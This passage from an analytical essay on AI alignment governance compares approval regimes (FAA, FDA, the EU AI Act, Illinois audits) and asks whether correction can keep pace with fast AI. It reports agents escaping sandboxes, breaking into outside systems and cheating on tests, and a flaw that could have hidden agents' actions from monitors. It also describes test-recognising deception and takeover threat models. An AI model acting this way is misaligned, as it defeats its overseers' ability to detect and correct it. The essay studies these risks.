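Neither they nor Grietzer gives figures showing where money has gone. The survey counts 291 papers with a social side and 206 purely technical ones, but totals for the whole period can't show whether researchers have moved from one kind of work to the other. The argument about money therefore identifies a plausible danger but doesn't show that it has happened.

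### Reports that people can trust

People can fix a fault only if they know about it, and they often depend on an AI agent's own reports to find out. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 repair requests a week for the housing office and gets 20 wrong. If it reports 18 of its mistakes, the staff can correct them immediately. If it reports none and the staff check a random 5 per cent of its work, they will find one mistake a week on average. To find 18, they would have to check about 900 requests, and the agent would save them little work.

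Supporters of the process view can answer that institutions have always dealt with people who lie. An auditor checks bank statements instead of relying on the treasurer's word. The housing office could likewise ask tenants whether their boilers work. LaCroix recommends audits, incident reports and independent evaluators, which all give people information that a developer might otherwise withhold. Developers' incentives also matter, because a company decides whether its training rewards a model for admitting failure.

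This answer shows that "every social process relies on honest systems" is too strong, but the answer works best when the result is easy to see, as with a boiler. If an agent has spent a week writing software or analysing medical data, most people won't have time to read the full record. They may ask another model to summarise it, but then they have to trust that model instead. Grietzer adds that research on helping AI understand social situations could also make it better at deception and manipulation.

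Of the four arguments, this one weakens the process view the most, because it identifies a technical trait that the view's remedies often require. But it doesn't show that the trait is enough, since a model can report its mistakes honestly to a company that then hides them from the public.

### A record with both questions in it

Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers say what they are aligning, to what and for whom. LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Both suggestions are better than just calling a system "aligned", but people also need to know whether training produced the intended aim. The housing office could answer the technical and political questions separately in a short record.

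| Question | The housing assistant in January |
|---|---|
| What are we describing? | The developer's model with the office's January prompt |
| What is it supposed to do? | Give accurate advice and refer anyone facing eviction to a lawyer |
| What shows that it does this? | It passed several hundred test questions, which were not designed to reveal hidden aims |
| Who chose the aim? | The housing office |
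| Who can challenge or change it? | The office can change it, but tenants have no formal way to complain |

Someone who holds the property view can judge the assistant's alignment from the first three rows, while someone who holds the constitutive thesis will want all five. Both can use the same record without first agreeing on a definition. If tenants win a right of complaint, the office should update the last row but not the third, since the assistant is no more reliable than before. If the developer finds a better test for hidden aims, the office should update the third row, but the test gives tenants no more say. Anyone who calls the assistant "misaligned" should say which row they mean and what evidence would change their mind.

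## Whether approval before release can be enough

What the housing office thinks it approved determines which later changes make its January record out of date. On the property view, it approved a model for a range of settings, so the approval lasts until the developer changes the weights or someone uses the model outside that range. On the maintenance thesis, the office can approve the assistant only for the time being and has to keep checking it. On the relational thesis, approval applies to a particular setting, so new users or a new task can end it. On the constitutive thesis, tenants must also be able to challenge the approval.

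One approval may be enough if neither the product nor its setting changes. It also has to be enough when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. But most AI products keep changing after release, so regulators need a rule for deciding which changes matter, as other industries already have.

### Aircraft and medical software

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while its maintenance and alterations follow the rules. Regulators call this continuing airworthiness. A small private plane generally needs an inspection every 12 months. If the FAA finds a dangerous fault in a design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect or repair every affected aircraft.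 In November 2020, it issued a directive that let the grounded 737 MAX return to service only with new flight-control software.

The FAA also sorts design changes by their effect. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. The manufacturer can make minor changes without first sending the FAA the details. Other changes are major and need the FAA's approval. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Boeing got the MAX approved as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s, so how much of a new version the FAA examines depends heavily on who judges how different it is.

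Engineers can usually estimate how a new bolt will affect a wing, but they can't do the same for a new line in a prompt. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code looked minor until wider tests showed otherwise. A regulator that copied the FAA's categories would therefore need test results before it could classify a change.

Amodei has proposed the FAA as a template for regulating AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wants a government agency to be able to block a model or pull it from the market. Of these proposals, the power to pull a model most resembles an airworthiness directive.

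The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software in advance. A company that applies to sell the software can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

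A company might sell software that looks for lung tumours in images from two makes of scanner, and plan to add other makes by retraining the software on their images. It would release a new version only if that version found at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a set of unseen scans and raised no more false alarms than before. A version that met both conditions could go out immediately, but the company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for heart disease too.

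The FDA judges both a company's software and its plan for changing it, which suits AI better than a single approval does. But a plan with a poor test can still allow bad updates. A plan that let OpenAI release any GPT-4o update that users liked would have permitted the flattering version of April 2025.

### What triggers a new assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act combines an assessment before sale with duties afterwards. Many of its rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must have the system assessed against the act's requirements. Except in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the provider usually does this assessment itself. After the sale, the provider must collect data on the system's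 performance throughout its life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

The act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count, which is similar to how the FDA's plans work. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and this could happen to a housing office that altered its assistant too much.

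The monitoring rules fit the maintenance thesis, while the rule about purpose is closer to the relational thesis. People who think someone has broken the rules can also complain to a national authority, an option the housing office never offered applicants.

However, the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they now start on 2 August 2028.

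Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the housing assistant, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

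Under these rules, a developer doesn't need official approval to release a model, but the European Commission can later fine the developer or make it withdraw the model. The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the model's life, so the duties continue through each update. The duties apply less broadly to models used inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its European duties, applies to models the company has released but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

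### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois passed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. From 2028, an independent third party must also audit them every year. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits.

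The auditors examine the company more than the model. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, they must determine whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass while selling a dangerous model, unless the auditors treated the weakness as a material gap.

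### Evaluators inside the companies

There is no equivalent federal requirement. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders can see.

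Anthropic had already promised that month to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since begun admitting them, on different terms.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

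OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, METR is studying the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

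Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but agrees that they fall short of the pledge.

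### Permission to keep training

All of these arrangements can examine a model that already exists. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

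卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in OpenAI's guidelines. After the team writes its case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The company should also have a plan to pause every run that depends on the case if someone later finds a problem that could undermine it, such as a security hole.

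This means a training run can lose its approval, much as an aircraft can lose its airworthiness. Safety cases also suit products that change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits each safety case to deployment "in a given context", so a new context needs a new argument.

In November OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), on the Greek technology site InfoCom, describes a further proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want every company to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this.

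### A word limit and a new model

Suppose the AI Act's postponed rules are in force and the housing office is in an EU city. Its assistant also assesses applications for emergency rent aid, which makes it a high-risk system. In March the office adds its eighty-word limit, and the assessments start leaving out medical evidence. In May the developer, a large frontier company, replaces the model with a version that has had more reinforcement learning.

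| Rules | Does the word limit need fresh review? | Does the new model need fresh review? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA categories, by analogy | Yes, once tests show an appreciable effect | Yes, as a major change |
| FDA-style plan, by analogy | Not if the plan covers prompt edits and the edited assistant passes the agreed test | Not if the plan covers new models and this one passes |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, if the edit was unplanned and affects compliance | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
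| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | No new approval, but the developer must keep assessing and reducing any systemic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | A new report if the model is new or substantially modified, but no extra audit |
| Embedded evaluators | No, because the edit happens outside the developer | Only if it falls within the agreed work |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | No | Yes, before the training continues |

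The word limit harms applicants, yet most of the rules for frontier AI don't cover it. That is reasonable, since those rules are meant to prevent catastrophes and a developer can't inspect every customer's prompt. But applicants must then rely on the rules for high-risk systems and on the office itself.

Under those EU rules, the office needs a new assessment if its edit affects compliance, but it may have to test the edit to find out. One remedy, suggested by the FDA's approach, is to run a short, agreed test after every edit and carry out a full review only if the results get worse.

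### Danger before the sale

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that rules requiring approval before release act too late. A car with a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until someone drives it on a public road. But an advanced AI system could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, for example by copying itself over the internet or manipulating staff. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

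Developers can move the checks earlier, as OpenAI proposes to do with safety cases. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that it also stops a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was false. These are the company's own measures. In Illinois, the law requires a developer's published framework to address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but the report on a new model is due only before deployment. The law only partly addresses the concern of Korzekwa, who accepts that product-safety rules may be useful alongside others.

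Korzekwa also argues that nobody can reliably judge an AI system from its behaviour in tests, which is a problem for repeated approvals as well as a single one. One of his examples is an experiment in simulated evolution by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his program tested the new organism in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying rates began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs, which never changed, and to stop copying themselves during the test.

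Ofria's program already inspected every change, so inspecting more often couldn't have helped, and he needed a different test. Repeating an audit of a model that recognises tests may be just as useless unless the auditors use new kinds of evidence, such as training records or interviews with staff. The need for such evidence is the best argument for embedded evaluators, and it makes the limits on whom they can talk to more serious.

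### Small firms and frequent changes

A small firm may be unable to afford reviews. The usual answer is to exempt small firms from the strictest rules, as the Illinois audit requirement does. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on behalf of OpenAI that federal safety rules should cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. But Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them compliance costs.

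Revenue thresholds also don't help a small firm whose product is high-risk because of its use. Suppose such a firm edits its prompt every week and each full review costs €20,000. Reviewing every edit would cost €1,040,000 a year. If the firm pays €40,000 for approval of a change plan that covers all but two of the edits, the plan and the two remaining reviews cost €80,000, plus the cost of its own tests. A regulator that wants continuing approval without driving out small firms therefore has a good reason to allow such plans.

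### Inspectors who need the company's permission

A company can produce the right audit documents every year without anyone learning much about its models. This risk is greatest when auditors only check whether the company followed a procedure. OpenAI's dissenting reports may help, though the dissenter is a colleague who could come to treat the job as a formality. The year between audits is also long compared with the time between some releases.

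METR has shown that an outside review can be more than a formality. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said publicly that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The same project shows how much inspectors can depend on the company they inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the evidence could increase the danger by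 showing other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but readers can't judge how far it justifies the redactions without seeing what Anthropic removed. A government inspector with security clearance could check the redactions without making the evidence public.

Evaluators can also depend on developers financially. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, yet it pays for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor.

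A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. AI regulators could copy this arrangement, but they would need a pool of qualified auditors who don't depend on the companies for other work, and looking for hidden aims in a model takes much more expertise than measuring a factory's emissions.

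## Whether continuing correction can keep pace with fast or superhuman AI

Even an honest, expert auditor can arrive too late. Rollbacks, audits and complaints all belong to a correction loop, the cycle in which people notice a fault, report it, understand it and repair it. The loop needs four things:

- errors that people can see
- errors that people can survive
- repairs that outrun the harm
- people who still have the power to make the repair

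All four conditions for correction were present when GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025. Users' feedback revealed the fault, society as a whole was never in danger, OpenAI took days to roll back the update, and the model had no way to prevent the rollback.

More advanced AI could remove these conditions by improving very quickly or by becoming much more capable than people. Although these dangers are separate, a fast "takeoff", the term researchers use for the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, would bring both at once.

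| What correction needs | What a fast takeoff does | What superhuman ability does |
|---|---|---|
| Errors people can see | Leaves less time to look | May leave people unable to judge the AI's work, however long they look |
| Errors people can survive | Little by itself | Makes a single failure potentially fatal |
| Repairs that outrun the harm | Lets AI change faster than institutions respond | Lets an AI act or copy itself before staff can react |
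| People who can still make the repair | May make people dependent on AI before they know its faults | May let an AI resist repair or talk people out of it |

A slow takeoff would give people years to improve their methods, but the resulting AI would be just as capable as one produced by a fast takeoff. If AI improved quickly and then stopped at a human level, institutions would fall behind for a while, but people could still work out what had gone wrong.

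### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In the first January, the housing office could drop its assistant in an afternoon, but nobody knows yet what it will get wrong. Ten years later, the office may know exactly which tenants the assistant fails, but dropping it would be much harder because the clerks who used to give advice have left and other departments have built their own software around its answers.

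Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the dilemma, and he wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. The housing office, for instance, might keep a few experienced clerks even if the assistant seemed to make them unnecessary. This is good support for the maintenance thesis, but it also requires people to choose a technology they will still be able to correct, a condition the thesis can easily leave out.

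A road network is hard to remove because people have arranged their lives around it. Unlike a road network, a superhuman AI with aims of its own might act to prevent its removal.

### When there may be only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people may have to align a superhuman AI on the first attempt. As long as AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, developers can learn from their mistakes, as other engineers do. Once a system is strong enough, a serious mistake could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it. Developers can test their methods only on the weaker systems, but the methods have to work on the first stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

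Much depends on how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger one. If ability grows in small steps, a model slightly too weak to escape control should be good evidence about one that is slightly stronger. A model with bad aims might also try to take control too early and fail, which would warn people. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on developers getting many such chances to fail and learn.

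Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a small gain in ability may give a model a new opportunity to take control. A model that wants control but expects to lose a fight for it has a reason to behave well until it expects to win. Its record up to that point would show no misbehaviour, and developers could not rule out such a model by adding more tests of the same kind, especially if it recognised them as tests.

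The argument shows that a good record of repairs is poor evidence about a failure that nobody could repair, because a company that has corrected a thousand faults has learned mainly about faults it could survive. It doesn't show that the first failure will be the last, which would also require a system with dangerous aims and safeguards too weak to contain it.

### How far AI moves between checks

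The threat from speed is easier to calculate. Researchers measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, or about 122 days, which is close to several estimates from 2026. Over *d* days, it grows by a factor of

2^(d/122)

A year contains three doublings, so the growth between two yearly audits is 2 × 2 × 2, or eightfold.

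| Interval | Days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4o's update to the end of its rollback | 5 | 3% |
| The EU's normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 | 9% |
| From an OpenAI agent's entry to an Australian government portal to notice to the government | 84 | 61% |
| From one yearly audit to the next | 365 | 700% |

Suppose an auditor finds in January that a company can supervise agents on one-hour tasks. By the following January, its agents may be doing eight-hour tasks. Its staff would then have a longer record to read, and more could go wrong before they read it.

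The calculation describes the newest AI, so it has little bearing on a product whose model stays the same all year. An agent that can work for eight hours is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous as one that can work for one hour. But the calculation is relevant to the Illinois audits, because they examine companies that keep building new models. For only one doubling to occur between audits, AI would have to improve at a third of the assumed rate, or the audits would have to take place every four months.

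The agent entered the Australian portal on 18 June 2026, and the government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. That period includes any time OpenAI needed to discover the entry, so it doesn't show how long the company waited to report it. Either way, the government could not check its systems for damage from an entry it didn't know about.

### What people corrected in 2026

Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached external systems during tests in 2026, and that Claude entered the systems of three real companies in one evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised acts by its agents.

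OpenAI responded to such incidents by pausing training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

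During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

On 22 October, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

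Society survived these errors, and people kept the power to repair them. No model is known to have resisted either pause. The record on noticing errors is worse, because agents might have escaped the monitoring that OpenAI relied on. OpenAI could stop its own training at once, but some of the organisations its agents had affected waited months for news.

These failures also involved systems that people could still contain. They show that a company can stop when something alarms it, even though Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI says the September pause hurt it competitively. They can't show whether a company would notice a problem in time, or be able to stop, if the system were much more capable than the company's staff.

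### Slow adoption and slow research

One reply is that AI will change the world gradually enough for correction to keep pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, and they divide technological change into three stages. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, creating a language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most recent progress in generative AI has been invention and that diffusion is still far off.

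A new model therefore won't necessarily change what most hospitals, courts or housing offices do next month. They first have to buy products, train staff and decide who is liable, and each delay gives people a chance to find faults. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects they can't predict, an approach they call resilience. This is close to the maintenance thesis applied to a whole society.

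Slow diffusion protects people from harms that depend on adoption, but the agents that reached outside systems did so from inside the companies that built them and needed no customers to do it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor rejecting the idea that AI is itself an agent in determining its future. If they are right, the incidents were ordinary security failures that companies can fix in ordinary ways, but if not, a model could do serious damage before any customer adopts it.

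A second reply concerns invention itself. A fast takeoff requires AI to keep speeding up the research that improves it. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each new generation halves the time needed for the next:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months

Four generations would arrive in under two years, and all later generations would arrive before month 24. But if research problems got harder as fast as the researchers improved, each generation would still take 12 months, and a yearly audit could examine every one.

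The evidence so far does not establish sustained acceleration of the first kind. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei accepted in his November essay that AI can't yet build its own successor, although it may be able to soon. Some impressive results also come from tasks with quick, automatic scoring. Business Standard describes how Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits by proposing a design, receiving a score from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. Feedback in much AI research is slower and less certain.

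The parts of the work that AI can't speed up also limit the total gain. If AI did four-fifths of a 12-month project instantly, the other fifth would still take 2.4 months. The project would be five times faster, but further improvements to the AI's share would save no more time.

Even without a runaway process, a single large speed-up could make a yearly audit too infrequent. If a fivefold speed-up carried over to the length of tasks AI can do, the doubling time for that length would fall from 122 days to about 24. Task length would then double 15 times in a year, growing more than 32,000-fold. Amodei, who has a better view than most outsiders, believes that AI's contribution to building the next generation of AI has accelerated sharply since the summer of 2026.

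### Slowing development to the speed of institutions

Developers could slow AI development if institutions can't keep up with it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

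In November, when Anthropic delayed its next model's training and introduced its 14-day wait, Amodei also proposed a law that would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, with limited exceptions for safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that he compares his company's wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

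A wait limits how many times a year AI can improve itself, if each round has to use the model from the round before.

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Training takes time too, so the true numbers would be lower. Companies could also keep using older models for research. Still, a 90-day wait would stop the intervals between rounds from shrinking towards zero, while a 14-day wait would allow a great deal of acceleration.

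The capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November address AI's ability more than its speed. They would form a flexible cap on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, rising as safety methods improved. According to Business Standard's summary, the reason is that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people could no longer understand its decisions. The first test for raising the cap would therefore be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Perplexity also doesn't directly show whether a laboratory's staff can still check the model's work.

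Both plans need someone to enforce them. Amodei wants Congress to do it because voluntary steps don't bind everyone. OpenAI left the question open. UA.News says competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be accused of forming a cartel. Governments have shown little enthusiasm. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

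A voluntary delay is also hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The post concedes that the company had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. But smaller research projects continued during the delay.

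The more basic objection is that a few weeks or months won't be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. If talks fail and China is determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

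Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he regards even Anthropic's standards as badly inadequate for superintelligence. Both critics distinguish speed from ability. Delay gives people time to look for a way to check systems more capable than themselves, but no delay guarantees that they will find one.

### AI that helps with alignment

AI might also help people do the checking faster. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that now help build their successors could help as much with alignment. The most relevant test so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

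The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each fault, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents shared their results, so they could build on one another's work. They could not use test questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model.

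The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model behaved well 60 per cent of the time and training raised this to 90 per cent, the method closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75 per cent. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

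The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

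Chen and colleagues make clear that the comparison is biased towards the agents. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and taking the highest of that many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try many more ideas than people can, and that people can then refine those ideas.

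A second experiment is closer to the situation that matters, in which a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its alignment training. Its best solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the same ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

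A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a confirmed case of cheating. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with its scores.

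The study's most important limit is that all ten faults already had tests. Agents need a score to improve, so the method offers little help with a new or rare fault. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They expect harder faults to appear only in work that lasts for days, where each experiment is slow. Alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. If so, using AI for research on both could widen the gap.

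*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that exists even if no AI agent cheats. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so agents could produce a convincing safety assessment with a serious mistake that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developer would then be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't. More research of this kind would speed up the correction loop but make it worse at revealing people's errors.

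### A safe start and correction afterwards

The process view does not need a technical guarantee as long as people can survive a system's failures and still repair it afterwards. The housing assistant meets this condition. Tenants can lose their homes because of its mistakes, so it needs careful testing, but the city can notice the mistakes, compensate people and change the assistant.

People need a guarantee about a system in advance if it could cause irreversible harm, or remove their power to correct it, before they could act. A fast takeoff makes either outcome more likely by giving people less time to respond. Superhuman ability can make either possible however much time they have. As Korzekwa points out, a system can be dangerous before release, so the guarantee may have to come during training.

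The guarantee need not be a mathematical proof or cover everything people might want from AI. Developers would have to give strong evidence either that the system can't defeat its safeguards or that it reliably reports its faults and accepts correction. This is a claim about a particular system, so the property view is right on this point. Continuing correction could then deal with bad advice, changing laws and disputed values, which the guarantee would not settle.

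Such a combination is more than a compromise between the two views, because each part protects the other. Suppose the trait of accepting correction has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each time a developer builds a new generation. Without checks, the chance that it survives 20 generations is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If independent checks catch nine losses in ten before the developer goes further, the chance of an uncaught loss falls to 0.1 per cent a generation, and the chance of avoiding one for all 20 rises to

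0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

A system that starts out safe gradually becomes unsafe without correction, and correction works only while the system still permits it. Even 98 per cent might be too low if the other 2 per cent included human extinction.

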